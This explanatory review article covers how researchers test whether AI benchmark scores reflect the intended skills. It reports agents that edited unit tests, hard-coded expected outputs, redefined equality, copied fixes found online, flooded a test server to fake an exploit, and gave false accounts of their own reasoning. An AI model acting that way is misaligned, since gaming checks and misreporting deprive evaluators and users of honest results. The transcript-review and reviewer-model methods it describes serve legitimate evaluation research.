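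The result was much worse on MicroVQA, a five-option test about microscope images. On the questions left after the same filter, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro from 68.8% to 23.2%, about what guessing would give. Some of that fall comes from the selection, because the filter keeps questions that the models got wrong without the image, and a model may choose the same wrong answer again when it sees the image. Even so, there is little sign that the images helped on those questions.

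The wording of the control also affects the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they didn't mention the missing image. Without the warning, models often described an image they hadn't been given and answered from the description. The team thinks that answering this way lets models use hidden patterns in the questions that they don't use when guessing. Alternatively, asking a model to guess may make it less thorough. Either way, an evaluator who only asks for guesses will underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

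Models' scores without the images vary widely across more recent benchmarks. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on the original MMMU. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six freely downloadable models scored between 1% and 9% without the images on a benchmark with carefully controlled phrasing. Designers can therefore write visual questions that models can rarely answer from the text alone.

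### What a surviving score leaves open

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when it sees each question with its options, and 50 when it sees only the options. It must have answered between 30 and 50 questions correctly both ways. The overlap can't exceed the lower score, 50, or be less than 30, because the scores add up to 130 and there are only 100 questions. The model therefore needed the question for at least 30 of its 80 correct answers.

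The two scores do not show how the model answered those 50 items when it had the question. It may have read and solved all of them, or it may have picked the option that looked right. It probably also got some of the 50 right by luck when it saw only the options. On a four-option test, a model that recognises the right option a third of the time and guesses otherwise will score 50%, because it guesses correctly on a quarter of the remaining two-thirds. The figure of 30 items that needed the question is accurate only if the model did as well as it could from the options alone. With better instructions or some training, it might have scored 60 without the question, which would leave only 20 that needed it.

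Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can contain a shortcut that a model doesn't use. shash42 argues that a cue matters even if current models don't rely on it, because a successful benchmark attracts developers who train towards it, and later models may well learn the cue. That is a good reason to repair the benchmark, but it isn't evidence of how an existing model got its score.

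Balepur and colleagues read 180 explanations that models wrote for their answers to ARC items when they could see the choices but not the question. Some reasons were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or worked out what the question must have been. When models tried to reconstruct the question, their version matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly. The researchers could not rule out that some models had seen the questions in training, though no reconstruction matched the original word for word. If the explanations are accurate, part of a choices-only score reflects the knowledge the exam was meant to measure.

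*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed exam items, supports this distinction. Models did much better on complete items when they could also answer them from the options alone. But when the toolkit took account of how the models had done this and flagged only the items with shortcuts, the models were slightly less accurate on the flagged items than on the rest.

A researcher can find out which route a model uses by making the two routes lead to different answers. Lapuschkin's team did this when they pasted the horse tag onto a car. Balepur and colleagues used a question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced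 the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle. The same swap with the question included would show whether the model relies on the odd one out even when it doesn't have to.

### Programming tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided the ambiguity by removing the intended route. A programming task usually comes with a specification, which describes what the program should do, and unit tests, short checks that run the program and compare its output with an expected value. The researchers used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the specification. In some tasks it changed one expected value, for instance from 2 to 3, and in others it added a check that contradicted an existing one.

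They built 349 such tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and confirmed that the known correct repairs now failed. They made another 103 from a set of programming puzzles. They instructed agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent that complied would score 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory checks, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, or that counted how many times the test had run it so that the same input could produce two different outputs. A few redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

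Newer models behave very differently from one another. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small tasks on the same principle and used them for a total of 120 runs per model. They counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or if its program passed the false test.

| Model | Runs with cheating, of 120 | Cheating runs in which it clearly explained the conflict |
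|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

Ozer and Nti had told the agents to implement the specification, but also that the team would accept the work once all the tests passed. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority and asking agents to report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar effect on their puzzles with contradictory checks, where stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Many of these passes may show how a model resolves conflicting instructions more than a determination to cheat. The conflicting instructions don't excuse the agents' reports, since nearly all the cheating agents had noted the conflict in their reasoning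 and most did not explain it clearly to the user.

An agent's motives don't affect whether its score is valid. NIST counts a solution as cheating on an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, and points out that loopholes disadvantage models that follow that intent. If an ordinary benchmark contained a faulty test, Claude Opus 5.5 would probably lose the mark and Gemini 3.6 Flash would probably get it.

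A pass on an impossible task shows that the agent took an unintended route, but it does not show how often the agent takes one when an honest solution exists. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, though the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to handle unexpected demands, and it would be harsh to call those passes cheating.

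### Reworded items, extra options and paired questions

Variation experiments keep everything needed to solve a problem the intended way and change something that shouldn't matter. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed names and numbers in the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, or added irrelevant remarks. In one problem about picking kiwis, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. The added remarks cut some models' scores by more than 60%, though a model that fully understood the problems would have ignored them.

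*Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) tests two other changes, partly on WMDP-bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge that also has shortcuts that let a model answer from the options alone. The first change was to add city names as wrong options, so that a question about which body cavity holds the pituitary gland might offer Delhi and Kyoto as well as "cranial". Going from four options to ten lowered the scores of GPT-4o and its contemporaries by 9% to 13% of their original value, and going to 26 lowered them by 11% to 17%.

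In another experiment, researchers put two questions in one prompt and asked for both answers. Scores per question on WMDP-bio fell by between 1% (Mistral Large) and 32% (GPT-4o mini). Counting per question matters because a model that gets 60% of single questions right will get both right in only 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), even if the pairing does no harm.

Ivanov and Volkov also tested explanations for the drop. One was that the layout confused the models, but scores still fell by 11% to 36% with a different layout. Another was that the models lacked practice. Training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on paired chemistry questions reduced the drop but didn't remove it, and showing models four worked examples made no significant difference.

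These drops are weak evidence of shortcuts. Delhi is obviously not the answer to an anatomy question, so a model that was only guessing could rule it out as easily as one that knew the answer. The extra options more likely interfered with how models choose from long lists. If so, the altered test understated what the models knew.

### The permuted alphabet

A well-known dispute over analogy problems is about this kind of ambiguity. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person on several new kinds of analogy problem, including ones made of letters. For example, if A B C changes to A B E, then M N O should change to M N Q, because the last letter moves forward two places.

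Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that models were relying on the familiar alphabet, which is common in their training text. In 2024 they gave people and models the same kind of problem with the alphabet in a scrambled order, printed in the prompt. Suppose the order begins T K A R W M B F. If T K A changes to T K W, then R W M should change to R W F, by the same rule as before. People still did well, but the models' scores fell. The models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, so they had not simply misunderstood the instructions. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

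Webb and colleagues replied that the change had added a second task. A model can recall that Q comes two places after O in the ordinary alphabet, but in a scrambled one it has to find the letter's position and count forward, which language models of the time did badly without help. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it solved the scrambled problems about as well as people did. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of their steps, but can look back at the printed alphabet. Keeping track may therefore be harder for a model than for a person.

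Lewis and Mitchell's check does not rule out the counting explanation, because it covered only one step forward or back and the problem above needs two. The success with programs supports Webb's reading, because GPT-4 still had to find the rule in the example before it could write a program to apply it. But GPT-4 had a tool in that test, so someone who wants to know what the model can do alone may not accept the result. Further versions of the test would help distinguish the two explanations.

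| Version | If the model can't apply analogies to unfamiliar material | If the model can't count reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled alphabet with a number printed beside each letter | Score stays low | Score recovers |
| Scrambled alphabet, no analogy: "Which letter is two places after A?" | Score is high | Score is low |
| Ordinary alphabet, with jumps of seven places instead of two | Score changes little | Score falls |

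The wrong answers would also help tell the two problems apart. A model that has found the rule but miscounts should often give a letter one place away from the right one. A model that falls back on the familiar alphabet would change R W M to R W O. A model could also have both problems, in which case its scores would fall somewhere between the two columns.

### Searching for cues automatically

Every experiment so far began with a guess about a particular route. Brannon and Terrace had to think of each visual cue before they could control for it, and MMMU-Pro could only remove questions that its four chosen models answered without the images. Brown and colleagues automate part of this work. They divide a benchmark's questions into five groups, train a language model on the text and correct answers of four groups, without the images, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each group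 has been the test group once. The model's improvement over its score before this training shows how much it could learn from patterns in the text.

| Benchmark | Untrained, without images | Trained on the other questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The researchers did not have to suspect a particular cue in advance. When they looked for the patterns afterwards, they found that the answer to more than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench was "2". In CV-Bench questions about which object was closer, the answer was the books in 60 of 64 cases. Testing an untrained model without images can miss such patterns. Before training, the model scored about the same on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench as on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had chosen questions that need the image.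 Training raised its score by 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions and by 5.4 points on MMStar.

On MMMU, by contrast, training added nothing, but GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, most likely because it already knew the material. Test designers therefore need to run both checks.

Brown and colleagues used what they had learned to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. The score of the video model they had trained on similar questions then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. This widened the gap between the two scores from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged on average. The drawback was a much smaller test with a different mix of questions.

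A stronger model might find cues that this one missed, so a small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark has none. The search also covers only patterns in the text of the questions and answers, so it would not find a flaw in the grading program. A coding agent might find one. shash42 asked a coding agent to look for shortcuts in a new dataset, and the team redesigned the whole evaluation because of what it found.

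## Expert reading of the models' written solutions

Altering a test shows how a model's score changes, but rarely how the model reached a particular answer. If the model writes down its rule or derivation, an expert can read it and judge whether it follows the intended route. This works for correct answers too, which error analysis leaves out.

### Rules for coloured grids

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles, each about a basic concept such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are similar to those in ARC-AGI but simpler. ARC-AGI, which is unrelated to the ARC science exam, is a series of tests that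 François Chollet started in 2019 to measure humanlike abstract reasoning.

The researchers tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, the models received each grid as rows of digits, where each digit from 0 to 9 stood for a colour. The models had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. The human answers came from an earlier study in which people saw the grids as pictures.

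The team then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit the examples.

One puzzle shows a row of colours, each represented by a digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. Suppose the row is 1, 4, 7. Each digit appears once, and the second smallest is 4, which is also in the middle. If the row were 4, 1, 7, the middle colour would be 1, but Claude's rule would still return 4. The digits are only labels, so their numerical order should not matter, but in this puzzle it happened to lead to the right answer. A person looking at red, yellow and orange squares could not have made the same mistake, because colours have no numerical order.

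The table shows the results for the text version, with the models allowed to write and run Python code.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Correct answers with the intended rule | With an unintended rule | With an incorrect rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
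| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

The last column makes that comparison less certain. If the human rules that nobody could classify were like the rest, the figure for people would be about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. The second case is unlikely, but a study that collected clearer explanations from people would settle the question.

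o3 gave an intended rule for 275 puzzles and got 264 of them right (96%). It gave an unintended rule for 137 and got 76 right (55%). Many of the unintended rules were therefore shortcuts that fitted the examples but failed on the next grid. Part of the difference may come from harder puzzles, which could make both an unintended rule and a wrong grid more likely.

Some unintended rules were better than others. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell that touched a black area reaching the edge of the grid. This is close to how a mathematician would define "outside", but it would miss cells in the middle of a thick magenta shape. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This often works because shapes higher in the stack hide parts of the ones below, but it would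 fail if the top shape were a hollow frame.

### The same puzzles as images

When the researchers gave the models pictures instead of digits, the scores dropped sharply. With Python, o3 solved 29.2% of the puzzles, Claude 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, o3 for 40.0% of the puzzles, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%.

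o3 gave a wrong grid for about half of the puzzles where it had stated the intended rule. Models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and visual errors like these appeared in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles without Python, which let it analyse the pictures with image-processing software.

The text scores therefore overestimated how often the models had found the intended concept, and the image scores underestimated it. Designers who saw only the image scores might have concluded that the models lacked the concepts, when much of the difficulty was in seeing and drawing the grids.

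### How well the findings hold up

Classifying the rules took some judgement. Four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of them on average. This corresponds to 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A more serious problem is that people saw pictures while the models saw digits. People might also have used the order of the digits if they had been given them, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on what people would have done. Developers and commentators had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the models' rules show that this inference is unsafe either way.

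The researchers replaced the digits in the public ARC-AGI puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@" to check whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, also depended on the digits. Its score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% on the first version of the test in one run, and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. It also fell on the harder second version. The colours and the rules had not changed, so a solver working with the intended concepts should have scored the same. But the drop does not show that GPT-5.2 was using the order of the digits, because it may process rows of digits more easily after seeing many more of them in training.

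Models now solve nearly all of these puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 on its *Results* leaderboard in November 2026. GPT-6.2 also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions.

The notes that models write during these games give some evidence of their methods. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an earlier model in the same family invented a compact notation for tracking each game. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3" in a plan to change the length of a mechanism with colour number 8. The 8 serves only as a name here, unlike in Claude's rule for the middle colour. Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do by trying moves at random.

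*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a follow-up by three of the ConceptARC researchers, tested whether models can do anything else with a rule once they have found it. The study used five models from early 2026 and 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program that carries out the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%.

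Some of that drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The researchers therefore compared five different tasks with one task repeated five times, using puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. The different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and the repeated task did so in 20.2%. When the researchers left out the task of inventing examples, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, so most of the benefit of using different tasks disappeared.

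Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved similar numbers of puzzles, but the extra tasks separated them. Gemini passed all five tasks 20.6 percentage points more often. We don't know how people would do on the five tasks, so it isn't clear how large a drop to expect from a solver who understands the rule.

### Correct answers without a derivation

In science and mathematics, a model can earn credit for a lucky or well-informed guess when a benchmark checks only the final answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and on a separate set that required full proofs, which experts graded. GPT-5 scored 65.6% on the short answers and 20.0% on the harder proofs. Google's best system at the time scored 80.0% and 65.7%. A guess earns nothing when the task is to write a proof, but the two sets contained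 different problems, so guessing can't account for the whole gap.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how models reached answers already marked correct. They define a solution hack as a solution that gets the right answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut instead of the ability the problem is meant to test, and so does not validly derive the answer. They use three questions to decide whether a solution qualifies.

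- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem was designed to test?
- Does it avoid the ability being tested, or is it just a different way of using that ability?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

One example is about the shape of a hanging elastic rope, which a solver should derive from the laws of elasticity. The model got stuck, wrote that it recalled a "known fact" that the shape is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The answer was right and earned full marks, but the model had not done the derivation.

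To see how common this is, 21 experts with PhDs read 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry without knowing an automated judge's verdicts on them. They labelled 35.2% as hacks. The sample contained a higher share of suspicious solutions than usual, because the researchers wanted enough hacks to study. Only one expert read each solution, so the study did not measure how often two experts would agree.

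They used these labels to build a better automated judge, in which three language models vote and no model votes on its own work. They then ran the judge on 3,528 solutions to hard problems, written by eleven models, and 603 solutions to easy ones.

| Type of problem | Solutions the judge flagged, all models | Strongest version from each model family |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and other easy problems | 2.2% | 2.2% |
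| Competition problems | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions written by experts in many fields. The middle column exaggerates the rise somewhat, because only strong models answered the easy problems, but the last column shows the same pattern. These percentages cover both correct and incorrect solutions, although the definition applies only to correct answers.

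Difficulty only partly explains how often the judge flagged solutions. The judge flagged just 16% of solutions on PHYBench, one of the hardest physics benchmarks in the study. PHYBench answers are usually formulas, which are harder to find by trial and error than a whole number or the name of a compound.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Among answers marked correct, the judge flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1). GPT-4.1's figure is less alarming because it comes from roughly 30 answers. The researchers had included this old model as a weak reference, and it got only about 10% of the problems right. The next highest figure was 28.8%.

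Ren and colleagues propose a second score, derivation-adjusted accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and the judge did not flag the solution. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, but the judge flagged 21.0% of those answers, so its adjusted accuracy was 38.0% (0.481 × 0.79). Kimi K3 had a slightly lower ordinary accuracy of 46.9%, but the judge flagged only 11.0% of its correct answers, so its adjusted accuracy was higher than GPT-5.5's, at 41.7%.

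The adjusted score depends on the judge's accuracy. On the solutions that experts had labelled, the judge found 63 of 103 hacks (about 61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (about 17%). Its detection rate was lowest in chemistry, at 44%. Recognising a hack there often means working out whether another compound would also fit the data, which the judge may not be able to do.

The researchers describe all their rates as lower bounds because the judge missed hacks more often than it wrongly flagged clean solutions. Whether that is right depends on how common hacks are. Among 100 solutions with 10 hacks, a judge with these error rates would find about 6 of the hacks and wrongly flag about 15 clean solutions, so it would report a rate of 21% instead of 10%. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary solutions must be lower than this, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.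 The researchers also used the expert labels to correct the rates from an earlier version of the judge, and the corrected rates were higher in all three subjects. The overall rates are therefore probably too low, but the rate for a single model, such as Gemini's 8.2%, could be too high or too low.

A further experiment tested whether models could have derived the answers they got by shortcuts. The researchers told three strong models that shortcuts were forbidden and let them say they could not solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest wording, ordinary accuracy on a set of hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. Derivation-adjusted accuracy should have risen if the models could derive many of those answers, but it fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

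It did rise on competition mathematics, from 51.9% to 56.2% under one version of the instructions. The models probably took some of those shortcuts because they were convenient, like the monkeys that memorised displays until the experimenters made them compare the pictures. The instructions also led the models to give up on some physics problems that they had solved properly without them.

### When a search proves the answer

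Ren and colleagues don't count every search as a hack. They allow trying out candidates if this is an accepted method for the problem and the check is conclusive. They also allow going through all the cases. One of their main examples is harder to classify than they suggest.

The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root of the number, about 200,162, and concluded that the primes must be nearby. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 and multiplied groups of six primes until the product matched. The researchers call this a hack on all three of their questions, because the model searched for the primes instead of deriving them from number theory, and confirmed only that their product was the given number.

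But matching the product is enough to prove the answer, provided the multiplication is right. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so if six primes multiply to the given number, they are the only possible answer. Even a mistake in testing for primes wouldn't matter, because the problem guarantees that the number has exactly six prime factors, so any six whole numbers greater than 1 with that product must be those primes. The search also doesn't depend on this particular number, because the sixth root always lies between the smallest and the largest of the six primes.

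The solution holds up on the third question. The answers to the first two depend on what the problem was supposed to test. The model found the primes by a sound method, which is enough if the designers wanted to know whether it could find them. But if they wanted to see a particular argument from number theory, the model avoided it, so its correct answer is little evidence of whether it could produce one.

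The table shows that other searches and guesses do not establish their answers. Its last row comes from a solution by the benchmark's designers.

| Problem | Method | Does it establish the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Find six consecutive primes from their product | Estimate their size, then test nearby numbers | Yes, because the factorisation is unique |
| Identify a thallium salt from its metal content | Recall one salt and check that it is 81% metal | No, because the model never checked the alternatives |
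| Find the longest round trip through 1,038 points on a circle | Recall a formula and check it for 4, 6 and 8 points | No, because it could fail for larger numbers |
| Compute a sum to seven decimal places | Prove that the omitted terms are tiny, then add up the rest by brute force | Yes, because the proof limits the error |

The brute-force calculation appears in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, a page of sample problems from a benchmark of very hard mathematics. A computer does much of the work, but the solver must first prove that the omitted part cannot affect the first seven decimal places. The thallium solution could have been repaired with much less effort. Two other salts, which are 77% and 87% metal, would have been easy to rule out, and the chemistry problem was meant to make the solver rule them out.

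An expert can tell from a written solution whether a search proves the answer, since that is a question about mathematics or chemistry. Judging whether the search bypasses the ability being tested also requires knowing what the designers intended, which the solution does not show. An expert who has to guess may label a sound but unexpected method as a hack. Checking each step for mistakes does not solve this problem, because a search can bypass the intended ability without a single wrong step. When Ren and colleagues tried an automatic step checker, it passed 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53.0% of the honest ones.

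### What the text shows about the computation

A valid proof in a model's written solution supports the answer no matter how the model found it, and shows that the model can produce such a proof. People also read the solution as a report of how the model reached its answer, but that report may be false.

One model in the study by Ren and colleagues wrote that it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime. The automated judge accepted the claim, but the expert calculated that the number was 23² × 1,867. Researchers who examined another model's internal computations found that it explained addition by the method taught in schools but computed the sum differently.

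Beger and colleagues checked whether the rules that models wrote for ConceptARC tasks matched the models' output grids, including the wrong ones. For every model, the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, in both text and images. This is useful evidence because a rule made up without regard to the grid would often disagree with it, particularly when the grid was wrong.

Different rules can produce the same grid. In the row 1, 4, 7, the colour in the middle position and the second smallest digit are both 4, so a model could use one rule and describe the other, and comparing its description with its answer would show no mismatch. A grid on which the two rules give different answers, such as 4, 1, 7, would be a stronger test. If the model said it picked the colour in the middle position but answered 4, its description would be wrong for that grid.

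The PotARCin tests come closer to this, because a model has to write its rule as a program that the researchers can run on new grids. Beger and colleagues looked at cases where the program was correct but the model got one of the other tasks wrong. The wrong answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time, and they conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. The figure is low partly because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. The result still shows that a model can write the correct rule and then break it in another task.

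The model also did each task in a separate session and could not see the program it had written, so some of the contradictions may be ordinary variation between attempts. When the ConceptARC researchers ran each of their three models three times on 48 puzzles, the overall rates hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles. The rule a model writes on one attempt is therefore weak evidence of how it will solve the same puzzle on the next.

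## Records of what AI agents did during tests

The transcript of an agent's test run records the commands the agent issued and the output it got back, so a reviewer can check the agent's written account of its work against what it did. Agents need this check because their tools give them more unintended ways to pass. A model that only answers questions can guess, pick up on a cue in the wording or recall the answer from training. An agent can also search the web for the solution, find it in a file the designers forgot to delete, or tamper with the scoring program.

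Much of the evidence comes from tests of hacking skill called capture-the-flag challenges. The designers hide a secret string, the flag, in a vulnerable computer system or a set of files, and the agent has to defeat the security to read it. The grader checks whether the agent submitted the correct string, but this can't show where the agent found it. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 40 challenges from past competitions for human hackers, and people have posted solutions to many of them online.

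In December 2025 CAISI published *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's review of CAISI's own archive of agent transcripts. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. They call it solution contamination when an agent obtains information that reveals the solution, and grader gaming when it exploits a weakness in the automated scoring.

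Solution contamination can affect even a task written after the model's training ended, because the agent finds the answer during the test. For example, programmers have already fixed the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so an agent with internet access can copy the fix from a newer version of the software, which the first person to fix the bug could not do.

### How transcript review works

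Transcripts are often too long for people to read every one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) collected 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 private hacking tasks, and many were longer than 10,000 words. A random sample can easily miss cheating when it is rare. If cheating occurs in 0.3% of transcripts, a sample of 100 will contain no cases about 74% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰).

Simple keyword searches don't work well either. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, tried to spot suspicious solutions from the command that first revealed the flag. Their detector marked as suspicious 28.2% of the solutions that came from a real attack and 29.0% of those with no visible support. The same command can be part of an honest analysis or just display a flag the designers left exposed, so a reviewer has to read the earlier steps to know which.

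Evaluators therefore use language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript. Each model receives the intended solution, the original score and a rubric. The rubric lists the known forms of cheating on that benchmark, gives examples of what does and doesn't count, and includes an "other" category for anything new. Each model reports any cheating it finds, the messages where it occurred and its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every successful cheat before it went into the results.

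CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having AI reviewers flag too much at first, for instance every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases that the models miss. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI and other organisations, adds that reviewing models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, so they should have to cite the passage. People should also check a sample of the transcripts that the models passed as clean, ideally without knowing the verdict. For very long runs, *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that condenses the transcript into an outline with links to the original passages.

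Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, compared AI reviewers with human graders. One task was to recognise transcripts in which the agent had access to the answer. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of these and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%.

If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contained such a case, at these rates GPT-5.4 would find 7 of them and raise about 158 false alarms, while Sonnet 4.6 would find 4 and raise about 50. Without human checks, most of the reported cases would be wrong. Human checks of those reports would not recover the real cases that the models missed. Unlike CAISI, Mohl and his co-authors didn't tune their reviewers to each benchmark, so a more specialised system may do better. Their human graders also sometimes disagreed about what counted as a flaw,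 and could see the models' verdicts while grading the final test set.

Reading transcripts can also reveal that a score is too low. In AISI's collection, one model refused to work on the task in about 30% of its transcripts. It often submitted the refusal as the flag, and the grader recorded a wrong answer. Its low score on those tasks was therefore not evidence that it lacked the skill.

### What CAISI found

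The rates in CAISI's review are lower bounds, because its reviewers may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of transcripts in which cheating produced a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

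These averages combine models with very different rates. According to CAISI, all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, a rate of 1.0%. On Cybench, GPT-5 passed three times with solutions it had found online and o3 did so once, while the other nine models never did.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none ever succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests that would grade their repairs, but this didn't raise their scores because the scoring system restores the original tests before running them. These failures suggest that successful cheating was rare partly because the graders were well built.

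### A crashed server on CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit a specific, publicly catalogued software flaw. The agent proves its attack works by causing a certain effect on a test server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. The grader keeps checking the server for that effect.

In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request exploiting a flaw in the server to trap it in an endless loop. Instead, GPT-4o flooded the server with data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a pass. Several other models also caused the required effect without using the intended flaw, often on the same few tasks.

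A reader of the score would have concluded that GPT-4o could exploit this flaw, the skill the task was meant to measure, but the run provided no evidence that it could. The transcript did show that the agent could take a server offline, which is harmful in itself, and an evaluator who discarded the run as cheating would lose that information. It is modest evidence of danger, because one test server is far easier to overwhelm than a commercial website with defences against floods of traffic.

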